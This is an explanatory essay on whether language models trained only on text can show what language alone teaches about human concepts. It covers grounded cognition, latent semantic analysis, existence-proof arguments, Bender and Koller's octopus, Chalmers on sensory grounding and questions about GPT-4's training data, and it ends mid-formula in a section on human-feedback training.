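# Language models as text-only learners: testing what language alone can teach about human concepts

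## The question, and the idea of a learner that has only read

People know that lemons are yellow and sour, that an egg needs a gentler grip than a hammer, and that grief usually lasts longer than annoyance. They learn some of this by looking, tasting, handling and feeling, and some from what other people say and write. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how much each source contributes to a concept, meaning the knowledge about a kind of thing that lets a person recognise it, describe it and reason about it.

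Some researchers now address this disagreement by using pre-trained language models to test what language alone can teach. These models are neural networks trained to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. A model trained only on text, or text-only learner, has no eyes, hands or body, so whatever it has picked up about lemons came from sentences that people wrote.

### Why people rarely settle the question

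The ideal experiment would raise a person on language alone, which nobody can do. Nearly everyone learns from both language and the senses from infancy, and what each contributes is hard to separate. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, illustrate this with the word "flower", which can bring to mind colours and shapes, the feel of petals, a scent, a memory and an emotion. An adult who knows that roses smell sweet may have smelled one or read about one, and has most likely done both.

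Researchers therefore look for people who lack one of the sources. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, reviewed this work and concluded that it rules out fewer explanations than one might hope. For instance, people born without hands generally understand other people's hand actions as well as anyone else does, which counts against the idea that understanding "grasp" requires having grasped something. But they have watched others grasp things all their lives, and this may make up for never having done it themselves. People born blind raise the same difficulty, because they still have touch, hearing and sensations from inside the body. Ostarek and Bottini consider colour the cleanest test, because only vision presents it directly. Results about colour, however, are a rather narrow basis for conclusions about smell or grief.

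Experiments on people with all their senses have a different weakness. In one common design, participants read that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, and then decide whether the object in a picture appeared in the sentence. They typically answer faster when the pictured eagle has its wings spread than when its wings are closed. Many researchers took this as a sign that readers form something like a visual image of the bird, but Ostarek and Bottini point out that the result is equally consistent with readers storing the information about wings in an abstract, non-visual form. The experiment shows that people use information about shape, but not what format that information has or whether they first learned about eagles from watching them or from books.

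### Two traditions

The first of two research traditions behind this debate is grounded cognition, where grounding means the connection of a word or concept to perception, action or the things it stands for. In *Grounded Cognition*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (2008) proposed that thinking relies on simulation, which he defined as "the reenactment of perceptual, motor, and introspective states" acquired through experience. When someone eases into a chair, the brain stores how the chair looks and feels, the action of sitting and the sense of comfort. Thinking about chairs later reactivates parts of that record. The opposing view is that the brain translates experience into amodal symbols, which keep no trace of the sense that supplied them, much as the word "lamp" looks nothing like a lamp. Barsalou added that simulations are usually partial and can contain errors, and that a person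 can think without being in any particular bodily state. He also counted emotions and other inner states as experience, so the theory may also help explain concepts such as grief. *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition* (Barsalou, 2020) lists the senses, the body, the physical environment and the social environment as four separate places where a concept can be grounded.

Part of the case for this tradition is the symbol grounding problem. If every symbol refers only to other symbols, it is hard to see how any of them comes to be about the world. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025), in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, use language models as their example. They argue that a model produces the sentence "an apple is red" only because "apple" and "red" often occur together, and that all it has for "red" is a set of neighbouring words such as "sunrise", "wine"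 and "communist". A person has the experience of seeing red. But they report that the most widely accepted position today is a hybrid, in which people use both sensory re-enactment and amodal formats, depending on the task. If so, much of the remaining disagreement is about how much people rely on each.

The other tradition starts from language. The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", and the American linguist Zellig Harris developed a related method for studying language through the contexts in which its elements occur. Under what their successors call the distributional hypothesis, words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, so a learner who tracks contexts can recover a good deal of meaning. Such a learner relies on distributional information, which is what can be inferred about a word from the words around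 it.

Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, turned this idea into a psychological theory and tested it on a large scale. Their puzzle was vocabulary. American schoolchildren of about twelve learn some 10 to 15 new words a day, yet direct teaching accounts for less than one of them, and the children's reading seems to offer too little information about each word to explain the rest. Landauer and Dumais suggested that text contains a vast number of weak relations between words, each nearly useless alone, which a learner can combine. Their method, latent semantic analysis, does this in four steps:

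1. Take 4.6 million words from an encyclopedia for young students, divided into 30,473 passages, and build a table with a row for each of 60,768 words and a column for each passage. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the passage.
2. Replace each count *f* with ln(1 + *f*) / *H*, where *H* is the word's entropy, a number that grows as the word spreads more evenly over the passages. Words that turn up everywhere then count for less.
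3. Compress the table with singular value decomposition, a technique closely related to factor analysis, so that 300 numbers represent each word.
4. Compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers. The closer the cosine is to 1, the more similar the words.

The compression matters most because it can reveal similarities between words that never appear together. Landauer, Foltz and Laham (1998) demonstrate this in *An Introduction to Latent Semantic Analysis* with the titles of nine technical memos, five about people using computers and four about the mathematics of graphs. "Human" and "user" never occur in the same title, and the correlation between their rows in the original table is −0.38. After compression to two dimensions, it rises to 0.94 because both words occur alongside "interface", "computer" and "system". The correlation between "human" and "minors",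 a term from graph theory, falls from −0.29 to −0.83.

Landauer and Dumais then gave their model 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. It scored 64.4%, against an average of 64.5% for a large sample of applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries. After a correction for guessing, it scored 52.5%, which dropped to 16% without the compression. The model ignored word order and, as they noted, "could not see or hear". Its performance was strong evidence that ordinary text contains much of what a person needs to pass a vocabulary test. But a synonym test measures only whether a learner knows which words are close in meaning, and a learner could do well on it without being able to pick out a lemon in a fruit bowl. Landauer and Dumais also warned that a model which solves a problem as well as people do, from the same data, may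 still solve it differently.

### How a language model learns by predicting words

Today's language models learn by predicting words, rather than by counting them as latent semantic analysis does. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) describe the procedure in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* The model receives a stretch of text and estimates what is likely to come next, and training adjusts its weights, the many numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Learning that "morning" often follows "Good" takes little more than a record of which words follow which.

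A sentence such as "She bit into the lemon and winced at how sour it was" requires more. Suppose that early in training, given the text through "how", the model assigns "sour" a probability of 0.001. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, here about 6.9. The training program changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then moves on to another piece of text. If "sour" later receives a probability of 0.5 there, the error is down to about 0.7. To get there, the model must acquire, without ever tasting anything, weights that somehow link lemons, biting and wincing with sourness.

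The two traditions disagree about how to interpret these weights. Lupyan and colleagues argue that a sufficiently powerful system that has to predict well learns the structure that produced the text, or "the world through human eyes". Friedrich and colleagues see sophisticated pattern completion. Both sides can accept every step of the training procedure above, so describing it cannot settle the disagreement.

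Researchers who look inside a model use two further terms, "vector" and "artificial neuron". A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as the 300 numbers that stand for a word in latent semantic analysis. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, where words with similar uses lie close together. In a modern language model, a word's vector also changes with the sentence around it, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". An artificial neuron, which only loosely resembles a brain cell, is a small unit of calculation inside the network. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple mathematical function. The result is the neuron's activation.

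This first round of training produces a base model, which continues text. It may respond to a question with an answer or with three more questions, since both occur in writing. Developers usually follow this with post-training, which uses example answers and human or automated feedback to make the model behave like an assistant. According to Lupyan and colleagues, post-training needs relatively little data, such as demonstrations of what it means to summarise a document, and works well only on a base model that is already large enough.

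The distinction between a base model and an assistant matters for the question of what language alone can teach, because the example answers and feedback used to train an assistant also teach it people's judgements. If an assistant rates the smell of a rose much as people do, the match could come from the original text or from what the developers added. Testing a base model rules out the second explanation.

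### The model as an experimental subject

The idea of studying a machine that has only read is older than today's models. Landauer and colleagues wrote in 1998 that a representation of reality drawn from text alone was bound to be "somewhat sterile and bloodless". They suggested that a machine with such a representation would, at best, know the world as a well-read nun knows about sex. But they also noted that writers put their perceptions, feelings and intentions into words, so a machine that learns from text has at least potential access to knowledge about them.

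The explicit proposal to treat a language model as an experimental subject comes from research on emotion. *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023; published in *iScience* in 2024) addresses a dispute about the role of language in emotion. On the traditional view, anger and grief come from distinct mechanisms in the brain and body, and people mainly use language to report them afterwards. On the constructionist view, the concepts people learn through language help determine which emotion they experience.

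Studies of people had not resolved this. Showing participants the word "anger" before a picture of a face changes how they judge the face, but it affects their access to the concept, not the concept itself. Patients with semantic dementia, who have damage near the front of the temporal lobe, cannot sort facial expressions into specific emotions. But the damaged region also connects to areas that process sensory information, so their difficulty does not isolate the role of language. Li and colleagues instead asked whether a learner with no access to sensation or movement can still acquire emotion concepts from language, a question a machine could help answer. They wrote that pre-trained models may serve as "ideal 'subjects' who learn about the world exclusively through human language".

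One reason for the word "ideal" is that a model trained only on text has no sensory input. A blind person also learns through touch and hearing, which complicates every conclusion about what that person learned from words. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that models let researchers estimate how much structure a learner can extract from large amounts of language alone, and compare different kinds of input. They compared models that they classed as trained on text (GPT-3.5 and PaLM) with models trained on text and images (GPT-4 and Gemini) to find out which features of concepts each group recovers. The absence of senses also narrows the question, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether emotional feelings are rooted in language use. They can, however, test whether a learner without feelings picks up enough about grief to recognise it in a stranger's message.

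Li and colleagues also valued access to the model's internals, an advantage Xu and colleagues did not claim. They chose RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in words hidden at random in its training text. It had not been tuned on user feedback, and its weights were publicly available. They could therefore record the activation of 36,864 artificial neurons for each of 27 emotions, a far more complete record than any scan of a living person's brain can provide. Xu and colleagues instead compared their models' answers with those of human participants on much the same rating questions, such as how arousing a word is or how strongly people experience a thing by smell. That method suits commercial models whose weights are private, but it examines only a model's outputs.

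Open weights also let researchers intervene on a model. Li and colleagues compare their procedure with techniques that stimulate parts of the human brain, and note that in a model they can target a single artificial neuron. They used ablation, which means switching off chosen units to see which abilities suffer. They found neurons whose activity tracked a particular attribute of emotions, such as how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and set those neurons' activations to zero. Since any damage might lower performance, they also switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison. Switching off the attribute-related neurons made the model's judgements of emotion less accurate, and more so than switching off random ones. Researchers could not do this to a healthy person's brain, but they can restore a model afterwards and repeat the experiment thousands of times.

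## What a text-only learner's success or failure can prove

Suppose that a text-only model answers questions about the colours of fruit just as people do. To turn this into a finding about language, rather than about one piece of software, a researcher needs four premises:

1. Text was the learner's only source of information about the world.
2. The learner matches people on some task.
3. The task measures the knowledge in question.
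4. Nobody built that knowledge into the learner.

If all four are true, at least one kind of learner can get the knowledge from text alone. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) makes a version of this argument about grammar: if a network learns some feature of language from text alone, that is evidence that learning it requires neither an innate grammar nor contact with the real world.

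### Where the argument can break

The premise that a model learned only from text fails if its training data included pictures, recordings or people's ratings, and outsiders often cannot check this for commercial models. An experimenter can also break the premise by accident. For example, a prompt that includes twenty human ratings of smells, only to show the answer format, also gives the model some information about how people rate smells.

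Language models usually match people only partially, so the results support only limited conclusions. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott describes one example in *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, a 2025 symposium summary by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues. He and his co-workers tested whether a model's responses to a story reflect a character's false belief. They did to some extent, but less than the responses of most people tested. This supports the claim that text can supply some sensitivity to other people's beliefs, but doesn't show that text can supply all of it.

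Most disputes are about whether the task measures the knowledge it is meant to test. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes two cases involving BERT, an early language model from Google. BERT did remarkably well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when Niven and Kao added altered items in which one part was negated, so that certain giveaway words no longer indicated the right answer. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT relied on how many words the two sentences shared. When they wrote items to defeat this strategy, it scored well below chance. Based on the original scores alone, people would have wrongly concluded that BERT had learned these skills from text.

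The extreme case is a machine, imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, that looks up a stored reply to every possible input. Trott, in *Language models and the ineffable*, uses it to explain what he calls differential construct validity, meaning that the same task may measure one thing in people and another in a model. Altered test items like those for BERT help, but they can only rule out shortcuts someone has thought of.

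An engineer could build knowledge into a model by typing in a table of fruit colours, but language models start training with random weights, so they contain no facts about strawberries at first. The design of a network can still make some patterns easier to learn than others. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews experiments by Kallini and colleagues, who trained small models on ordinary English and on English with its words shuffled in various ways. The models did best on ordinary English, which suggests that their design already favours the structures found in natural languages. Such a bias matters for arguments about innate grammar, and *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (Baroni, 2021) quotes several researchers who treat a network's success as evidence about what people must be born with. It matters much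 less for learning about fruit, because a preference for certain kinds of word order contains no information about strawberries.

### Why success proves more than failure

Trott had long assumed that people use their physical experience of rocks and vases to work out that "it" refers to the vase in "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke." Yet some models trained only on text respond to sentences like this much as people do. If the four premises hold in such a case, then it is possible to work out what "it" refers to without having handled objects. One model is enough to show that this is possible, which is why Trott calls the result a proof of concept and others call it an existence proof.

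Linguists had the same argument earlier about grammar. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that, for many classes of languages, no learner who hears only correct sentences is guaranteed to find the right grammar. Many readers concluded that children must be born with knowledge of grammar, but Millière points out that the theorem depends on assumptions that real language learning very probably does not meet. Language models then learned a good deal of grammar from text. Mahowald and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, conclude that this has already overturned claims that the statistics of language could never teach its hierarchical structure. Millière agrees that such strong claims have been overturned, but adds that this does not show that children learn grammar the same way.

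An existence proof is useful partly because people are bad at guessing what a body of text can teach. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, makes this point about English questions. To turn "My walrus that will eat can giggle" into a question, a child has to move "can" to the front and leave "will" where it is. Linguists have often judged that children hear too little evidence to learn this rule unaided. Instead of relying on such judgements, Linzen proposes training a network on what children hear. Intuitions about whether reading can teach anyone that lemons are sour can be tested in the same way, by training a network on text.

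Failure is much weaker evidence than success. At the 2025 symposium, Anna Ivanova of Georgia Tech reported that language models consistently do worse on physical and spatial knowledge, and concluded that language alone "might be insufficient" for acquiring it or using it effectively. Her caution is appropriate, because the models may have been too small, their training may have lacked the relevant texts, or the questions may not have brought out what they had learned. The evidence would be stronger if the gap persisted as models grew, and if it closed when researchers added pictures to the training but not when they added the same amount of text. Xu and colleagues' comparison of models trained on text with models trained on text and images is a step towards such evidence.

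Even so, no number of failed models could show that something cannot be learned from text. That would take an argument about every possible learner. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, provide one for a particular kind of meaning, namely what a speaker intends on a given occasion. Call this intended meaning *M*, the utterance *U*, and the context *C*, which covers everything else that speaker and listener share, including the scene around them and the conversation so far. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits. For someone who has only the words, the remaining uncertainty about the meaning has two parts:

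*H*(*M* | *U*) = *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) + *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*)

The first part is what remains uncertain even to a listener who knows the context. It is usually small, because people mostly understand one another. The other part is the information that only the context can supply. From this sum Cheng and Cotterell derive a ceiling on *p*, the probability that a system working from the words alone picks the right one of *n* possible meanings:

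*p* ≤ 1 − [*H*(*M* | *U*) − *H*₂(*p*)] / log₂(*n* − 1)

Here *H*₂(*p*) is a correction of at most one bit. If an utterance leaves five possible meanings equally likely, the uncertainty is about 2.32 bits and the ceiling is 0.2, the same as guessing. More training text cannot raise the ceiling, because the utterance doesn't contain the missing information.

One of Cheng and Cotterell's tests uses a game in which two people see the same three colour chips and one of them describes a target chip, for example as "darkish red". The listener knows which chip is meant because they can see all three. Cheng and Cotterell took 38,975 successful rounds and tried to recover the target colour from the internal activations of six models that had received only the description. For the tolerance they highlight, the theoretical maximum accuracy is 0.70, and every model scored below it. In another test, models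 had to identify the pronoun a speaker intended in Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which omit the pronoun. Neither text-only models nor models also trained on images did much better than a simple rule of using the pronoun if it is there and guessing "I" otherwise.

Training on images unsurprisingly made so little difference, because the models lacked the scene in front of the speaker. A person who found the words "darkish red" on a slip of paper would lack it too, so the ceiling also applies to human readers. It limits what anyone can recover from one utterance out of context, but it doesn't apply to facts that stay the same across thousands of utterances. For example, a reader can learn from recipes what colour strawberries are without having been in a particular kitchen.

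### Four claims about a strawberry

A report that "language teaches us about colour" can mean several things, which discussions of language models often run together:

- Text contains the knowledge.
- Some learner can extract it from text.
- People can extract it from language.
- People do learn it from language.

Each claim implies the ones above it but not the ones below it. A text-only model's success shows that some learner can extract the knowledge from text, and therefore that text contains it, but doesn't establish either claim about people.

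The fact that strawberries are red is certainly in text, though not always stated directly, because people rarely write down what everyone knows. Bender and Koller give the example of four-legged dogs, which are far more common in the world than the phrase "four-legged dog" is in print. Similarly, a writer has more reason to mention a strawberry's color when it is white or still green. But descriptions of jam stains, lipstick and sunburn provide plenty of indirect evidence, which a learner can combine much as latent semantic analysis combined weak relations between words.

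To test whether a learner can extract the fact that ripe strawberries are red, a researcher might give a base model the words "The colour of a ripe strawberry is" and see whether it assigns a high probability to "red". A model could pass because it had memorized that one sentence. The evidence would be stronger if the model also grouped strawberries by colour with fire engines rather than limes, and predicted that they are easier to spot among leaves than on a red tablecloth.

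We don't need a model to show that people can learn from language that strawberries are red, because someone who has never seen one can learn it from a single sentence. It is much harder to draw conclusions about people from a model's success when the knowledge, such as whether scarlet looks more like crimson or orange, has to be pieced together from a vast number of hints. In *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, Warstadt and Bowman (2022) estimated that the most effective models trained on roughly a thousand times as much language as a typical child receives. They argue that a model's success is evidence about human learning only if the model had no significant advantage over people. The gap has since grown, and Millière estimates that it is 10,000 to 100,000 times for the largest models. A person reading day and night at 238 words a minute, a typical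 speed for non-fiction, would need about 8,000 years to read a trillion words.

Not everyone learns the colour of strawberries from language. A sighted two-year-old with a bowl of strawberries probably sees the colour before anyone mentions it, while a blind two-year-old has to be told. Both end up knowing the same fact, and only studies of people, not a model's success, can show how each of them learned it.

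If a text-only model acquires a certain kind of knowledge, that counts against the view that such knowledge is impossible without senses. It doesn't count against Barsalou's proposal that people think by re-enacting experience, because that proposal is about how people work. As Chalmers (2024) points out in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Barsalou himself allows that artificial systems might have concepts without any sensory format.

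### Text comes from people who can see

Somebody had to look at strawberries before anyone could write that they are red. A model that learns this from text relies on that person's perception, much as a student relies on experiments that other people carried out. The model's success shows that not every learner has to perceive the colour, but it does not show that perception is dispensable. A community in which nobody had ever seen anything would have no colour words, so a model trained on its books would learn nothing about red.

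Critics and defenders of language models largely agree about this, though they draw different lessons from it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, treat it as the reason learning from text can work at all. People's concepts shaped the text they produced, so the text carries traces of those concepts, just as the moon's path carries traces of gravity from which an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity. They also cite a mathematical result about dynamical systems, that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several changing quantities from a record of just one of them over time. Text might likewise be a limited record from which a learner can rebuild some of the structure of human thought. This analogy does not prove that text preserves enough information, but it is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims that text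 obviously cannot.

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compare a language to a codebook that a community maintains together. Each word is an index into the book, and the content it points to is in the hearer's head, put there by the senses. Text, on their account, contains the indices and the relations between them but not the content. A text-only learner can therefore discover which entries are alike and how they combine, but has to infer the rest of each entry from its neighbours.

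Chalmers calls long training on descriptions of sights and sounds "an indirect sort of sensory grounding". If he is right, "text-only" describes how the information reached the model, not where it came from. The model's success would still be an existence proof that words can convey knowledge from someone who can see to a learner who cannot, but that knowledge would come at least partly from the senses.

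### The octopus and the question of meaning

Some critics think the argument fails at an earlier step, because a learner that has only word patterns has no meanings at all, and so has nothing that counts as knowledge. Bender and Koller's story about an octopus is the best-known statement of this view.

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B had said in response to similar messages.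 This may satisfy A, but only because A assumes there is a mind with intentions behind the words. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help.

The story rests on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intents it can evoke, that is, what a speaker may want to get across by using it. These intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants someone to open. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. A learner that receives only expressions never observes the intents, so it cannot learn the relation, however much text it receives. In Bender and Koller's second example, a model trains on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing to link the two. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many dogs are jumping.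 Bender and Koller admit that the test is absurdly unfair, and their point is that it is unfair because nothing in the training connected words to things.

Lake and Murphy (2020) make a related case from psychology in *Word meaning in minds and machines*. They describe a word as a pointer to a concept, which perception and action connect to the world. For example, someone who hears "that knife is dirty" at dinner can find the knife, see what is wrong with it and fetch a clean one. Lake and Murphy judged that the text-trained systems of the time modelled the similarity between words fairly well, but could not support this range of behaviour.

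The octopus story contains two claims. The first is that a text-only learner has no meanings. This follows almost automatically from the definition, a complaint also made in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023). Bender and Koller's discussion of translation shows how little any evidence could affect this claim. They grant that their conclusion would seem to be threatened if a system trained on separate texts in two languages, without any translations, learned to translate as well as a system trained with them. But they would then infer that accurate translation does not require understanding.

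The other claim is an empirical prediction that a system trained only on text will fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and it has held up less well. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, for help with a bear and some sticks, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give usable advice. Some language models have also passed the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person in a written conversation. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) cites this as proof that the statistics of text are enough to predict language masterfully without grounding. That goes a little too far here, because the models that passed were assistants that had also been through post-training. Still, failures like GPT-2's no longer support the prediction, and the word "sufficiently" makes it hard to say what success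 would refute it.

Piantadosi and Hill dispute the definition, arguing that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference, the link between a word and the things it stands for, is the key to meaning. People understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and "aphid-sized accordion", which nobody has ever made. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be a barcode, or be larger than a house, and in a country of intelligent ants it might be a smell. It is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. This is an example of conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Text is full of evidence about those relations. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps, because the change in their concept of payment also changed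 their concept of a stamp.

The reply is convincing for stamps and justice, and less so for red. A learner can work out from red's relations to other concepts that it is closer to orange than to green and that it goes with blood and stop signs, but most people would say that this leaves out the main thing, which is what red looks like. Piantadosi and Hill do not really deny this. They count reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others, and accept that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Bender and Koller accept that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning", though only an incomplete reflection of it. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether an incomplete meaning counts as meaning. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-technology researchers in a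 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### Knowing about red, referring to red and experiencing red

The dispute is easier to handle once three senses of "having" the concept of red are separated. A learner might know about red, meaning that it can state facts about the colour and draw conclusions from them. It might refer to red, so that the word "red" in its output is about that colour and not merely a string of letters. Or it might experience red, as a sighted person does when looking at a strawberry.

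Chalmers asks whether a being with no senses could think at all. His example is a "pure thinker", which has never had any senses and has no mental images. It is easy to imagine one that does arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers argues that if we can coherently imagine such a being, then it is possible, unless something about the nature of thought rules it out. He considers several possible obstacles, including the view that sensory experience forms part of every concept. He finds that view plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". He describes his arguments as far from conclusive, and they will not persuade readers who doubt that imagining something shows it is possible. He concludes that language models' lack of senses is not, by itself, a reason to say that they cannot think, but he does not claim that they do.

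A closer parallel to a language model is what Chalmers calls a pure thinker/talker, which can also take in and produce language. It could know a great deal about red. Chalmers compares it to Mary, who in a thought experiment has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour. Mary can use the word "red" correctly and answer difficult questions about it, but she only partly grasps the concept because she has never seen the colour.

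Chalmers argues that such a being could also refer to red. Most people who talk about Barack Obama have never met him. They refer to him because their use of the name goes back, through other speakers, to the man. Similarly, the philosopher Hilary Putnam observed that people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still mean elms when they say "elm", because others in their community can tell the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen have argued that language models may inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text in much the same way. If they are right, the octopus may well be referring to coconuts when it uses the word, even though it could not pick one out of a pile. Bender and Koller's story does not separate the ability to refer to coconuts from the ability to recognize them, and only the inability to recognize them follows directly from the octopus never having seen the islands.

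Chalmers thinks that a being without senses could not fully master concepts that depend on experience, such as "red", "painful" and "loud", or perhaps some concepts of bodily movement and space.

Almost every experiment on text-only models tests only the first of these abilities. A model that groups strawberries with fire engines has learned something about red. Whether its word "red" refers to the colour depends on one's theory of reference, and a score on a colour task can't show which theory is right. The score also gives no reason to think that the model experiences red, or that a person could do without that experience.

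### What people cannot put into words

Trott also points out a limit on what this method can show. A researcher testing a text-only model has to ask questions and accept answers in words, so nobody can write a test for knowledge that people cannot express. If people can express the knowledge well enough to write the test, they can also express it in the texts a model learns from, and it is hard to see why no learner could acquire it from them. Trott's example of something hard to express is a face. Most of us recognise hundreds of faces, yet no description of one seems quite to fit unless it compares the face to one the listener already knows.

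Testing a text-only model can show what language carries, but almost nothing about what language leaves out. If a model matched people on 900 of 1,000 tests, a researcher could not conclude that language carries 90% of human knowledge, because the tests covered only things that someone had managed to put into words.

What people can express also varies from one language to another. Trott describes work by Stephen Levinson and Asifa Majid on experiences that are hard or impossible to describe. English speakers agree much more on names for things they see than on names for smells. The Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, name smells as consistently as they name what they see. So if a model trained on English text knew little about smell, the reason might be a gap in English vocabulary rather than a limit of language in general. A model trained on enough Jahai text might do better, but that much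 text isn't available.

Pain is a harder case. In *The Body in Pain*, the critic Elaine Scarry wrote that physical pain destroys language. The McGill Pain Questionnaire asks patients to choose among words such as "flickering", "pulsing", "throbbing" and "beating". These words convey that the pain is rhythmic, which may help a doctor work out its cause. A text-only model could learn from medical writing which of these words belong together and which illnesses they suggest. It could then do well on questions about the questionnaire without ever having been in pain. Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion about colour. He suggests that if Mary were a perfect reasoner, it is not clear that seeing red for the first time would allow her to answer any new question. If so, her score on any written test might be the same before and after.

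Researchers can partly avoid the problem by having people judge how similar two actual colours or sounds are, while the model judges the same pairs from written descriptions. At the 2025 symposium, Thomas Griffiths presented research on how much of people's sensory judgement a language model can predict. Because the human answers depend on looking and listening, the comparison can reveal failures that a purely verbal quiz would miss. But the model still relies on someone's description of each colour or sound, so when it gets a pair wrong, the cause may be the limits of language in general, that particular model, or just the description it was given.

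## What the model was trained on, and whether it was only text

It can be hard to establish whether a model learned only from text. The developers of many well-known models have not published their training data, and researchers have disagreed even about whether a model learned from pictures.

### Images: two descriptions of GPT-4

Two studies describe the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 differently, and at least one of the descriptions is probably wrong. Xu and colleagues, who collected word ratings from GPT-4 between 28 May and 11 June 2023, counted it among the models trained on text and images. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) compared people born blind with gpt-4-0613, which it described as "trained exclusively on text". The "0613" stands for 13 June, so the two teams used successive versions of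 GPT-4. However, the training data for both versions ended in September 2021, and OpenAI is unlikely to have trained a new model from scratch between them.

Xu and colleagues cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which calls GPT-4 a "multimodal model" that accepts images and text. This describes what users could eventually give the finished system, but it reveals little about how the system learned, because OpenAI withheld all details of how it assembled the training data. The report also lists exam results for a "GPT-4 (no vision)". That label could mean the same model tested without the pictures, or a separate model never trained on images. On the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination, which has no pictures, GPT-4 scored 169 and the no-vision version scored 165. The gap might mean that they were separate models, or it might be chance variation between runs.

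OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which neither team cites, is more direct. It covers the version of GPT-4 that could describe photographs, and states that its training process was the same as GPT-4's. The model first learned to predict the next word from "a large dataset of text and image data", and was then trained with human feedback.

Hauptman and colleagues give no source for their description. They may have been describing the interface. In 2023 OpenAI offered image input to developers under a separate name, gpt-4-vision-preview, which *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023) lists alongside gpt-4-0613. But a model that accepts only text from its users may still have learned from images. The published evidence favours Xu and colleagues' description, though it doesn't quite prove that every version OpenAI sold was trained the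 same way.

This matters most for one of Hauptman and colleagues' inferences. They reasoned that if a model without senses estimates the number of colours in a fairy-tale book much as people do, then language must contain the information. If GPT-4 learned from pictures of such books, its estimates don't show that language contains it. Their findings about blind people do not depend on the model. They could repeat the model's part of the study with a model whose developers document that it learned only from text.

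Xu and colleagues' main claim about text-only learning rests on GPT-3.5 and PaLM, so it doesn't depend on what GPT-4 was trained on. They also compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 to estimate what images add, an analysis they describe as a pilot. This estimate is less certain because the two models may also differ in size, training text and post-training, and OpenAI has not said by how much. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, an open text model, performed about as well as GPT-4 on their ratings, so at least some of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 may not have come from images.

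### Feedback from people with bodies

Post-training is a second way for information from outside the text to get in. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the procedure behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
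2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences.
3. The researchers then adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its answers scored highly with the reward model.

The contractors had sensory experience that could inform their rankings. Someone who ranks "lemons taste sharp" above "lemons taste dusty" is relying on having tasted a lemon, and the ranking passes some of that experience on to the model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that it does not alter their main findings, because a penalty in the last stage of training keeps the model from moving far from its pre-trained version.

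In Ouyang and colleagues' procedure, the model's score for an answer *y* to a request *x* is

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [*π*<sub>RL</sub>(*y* | *x*) / *π*<sub>SFT</sub>(*y* | *x*)]

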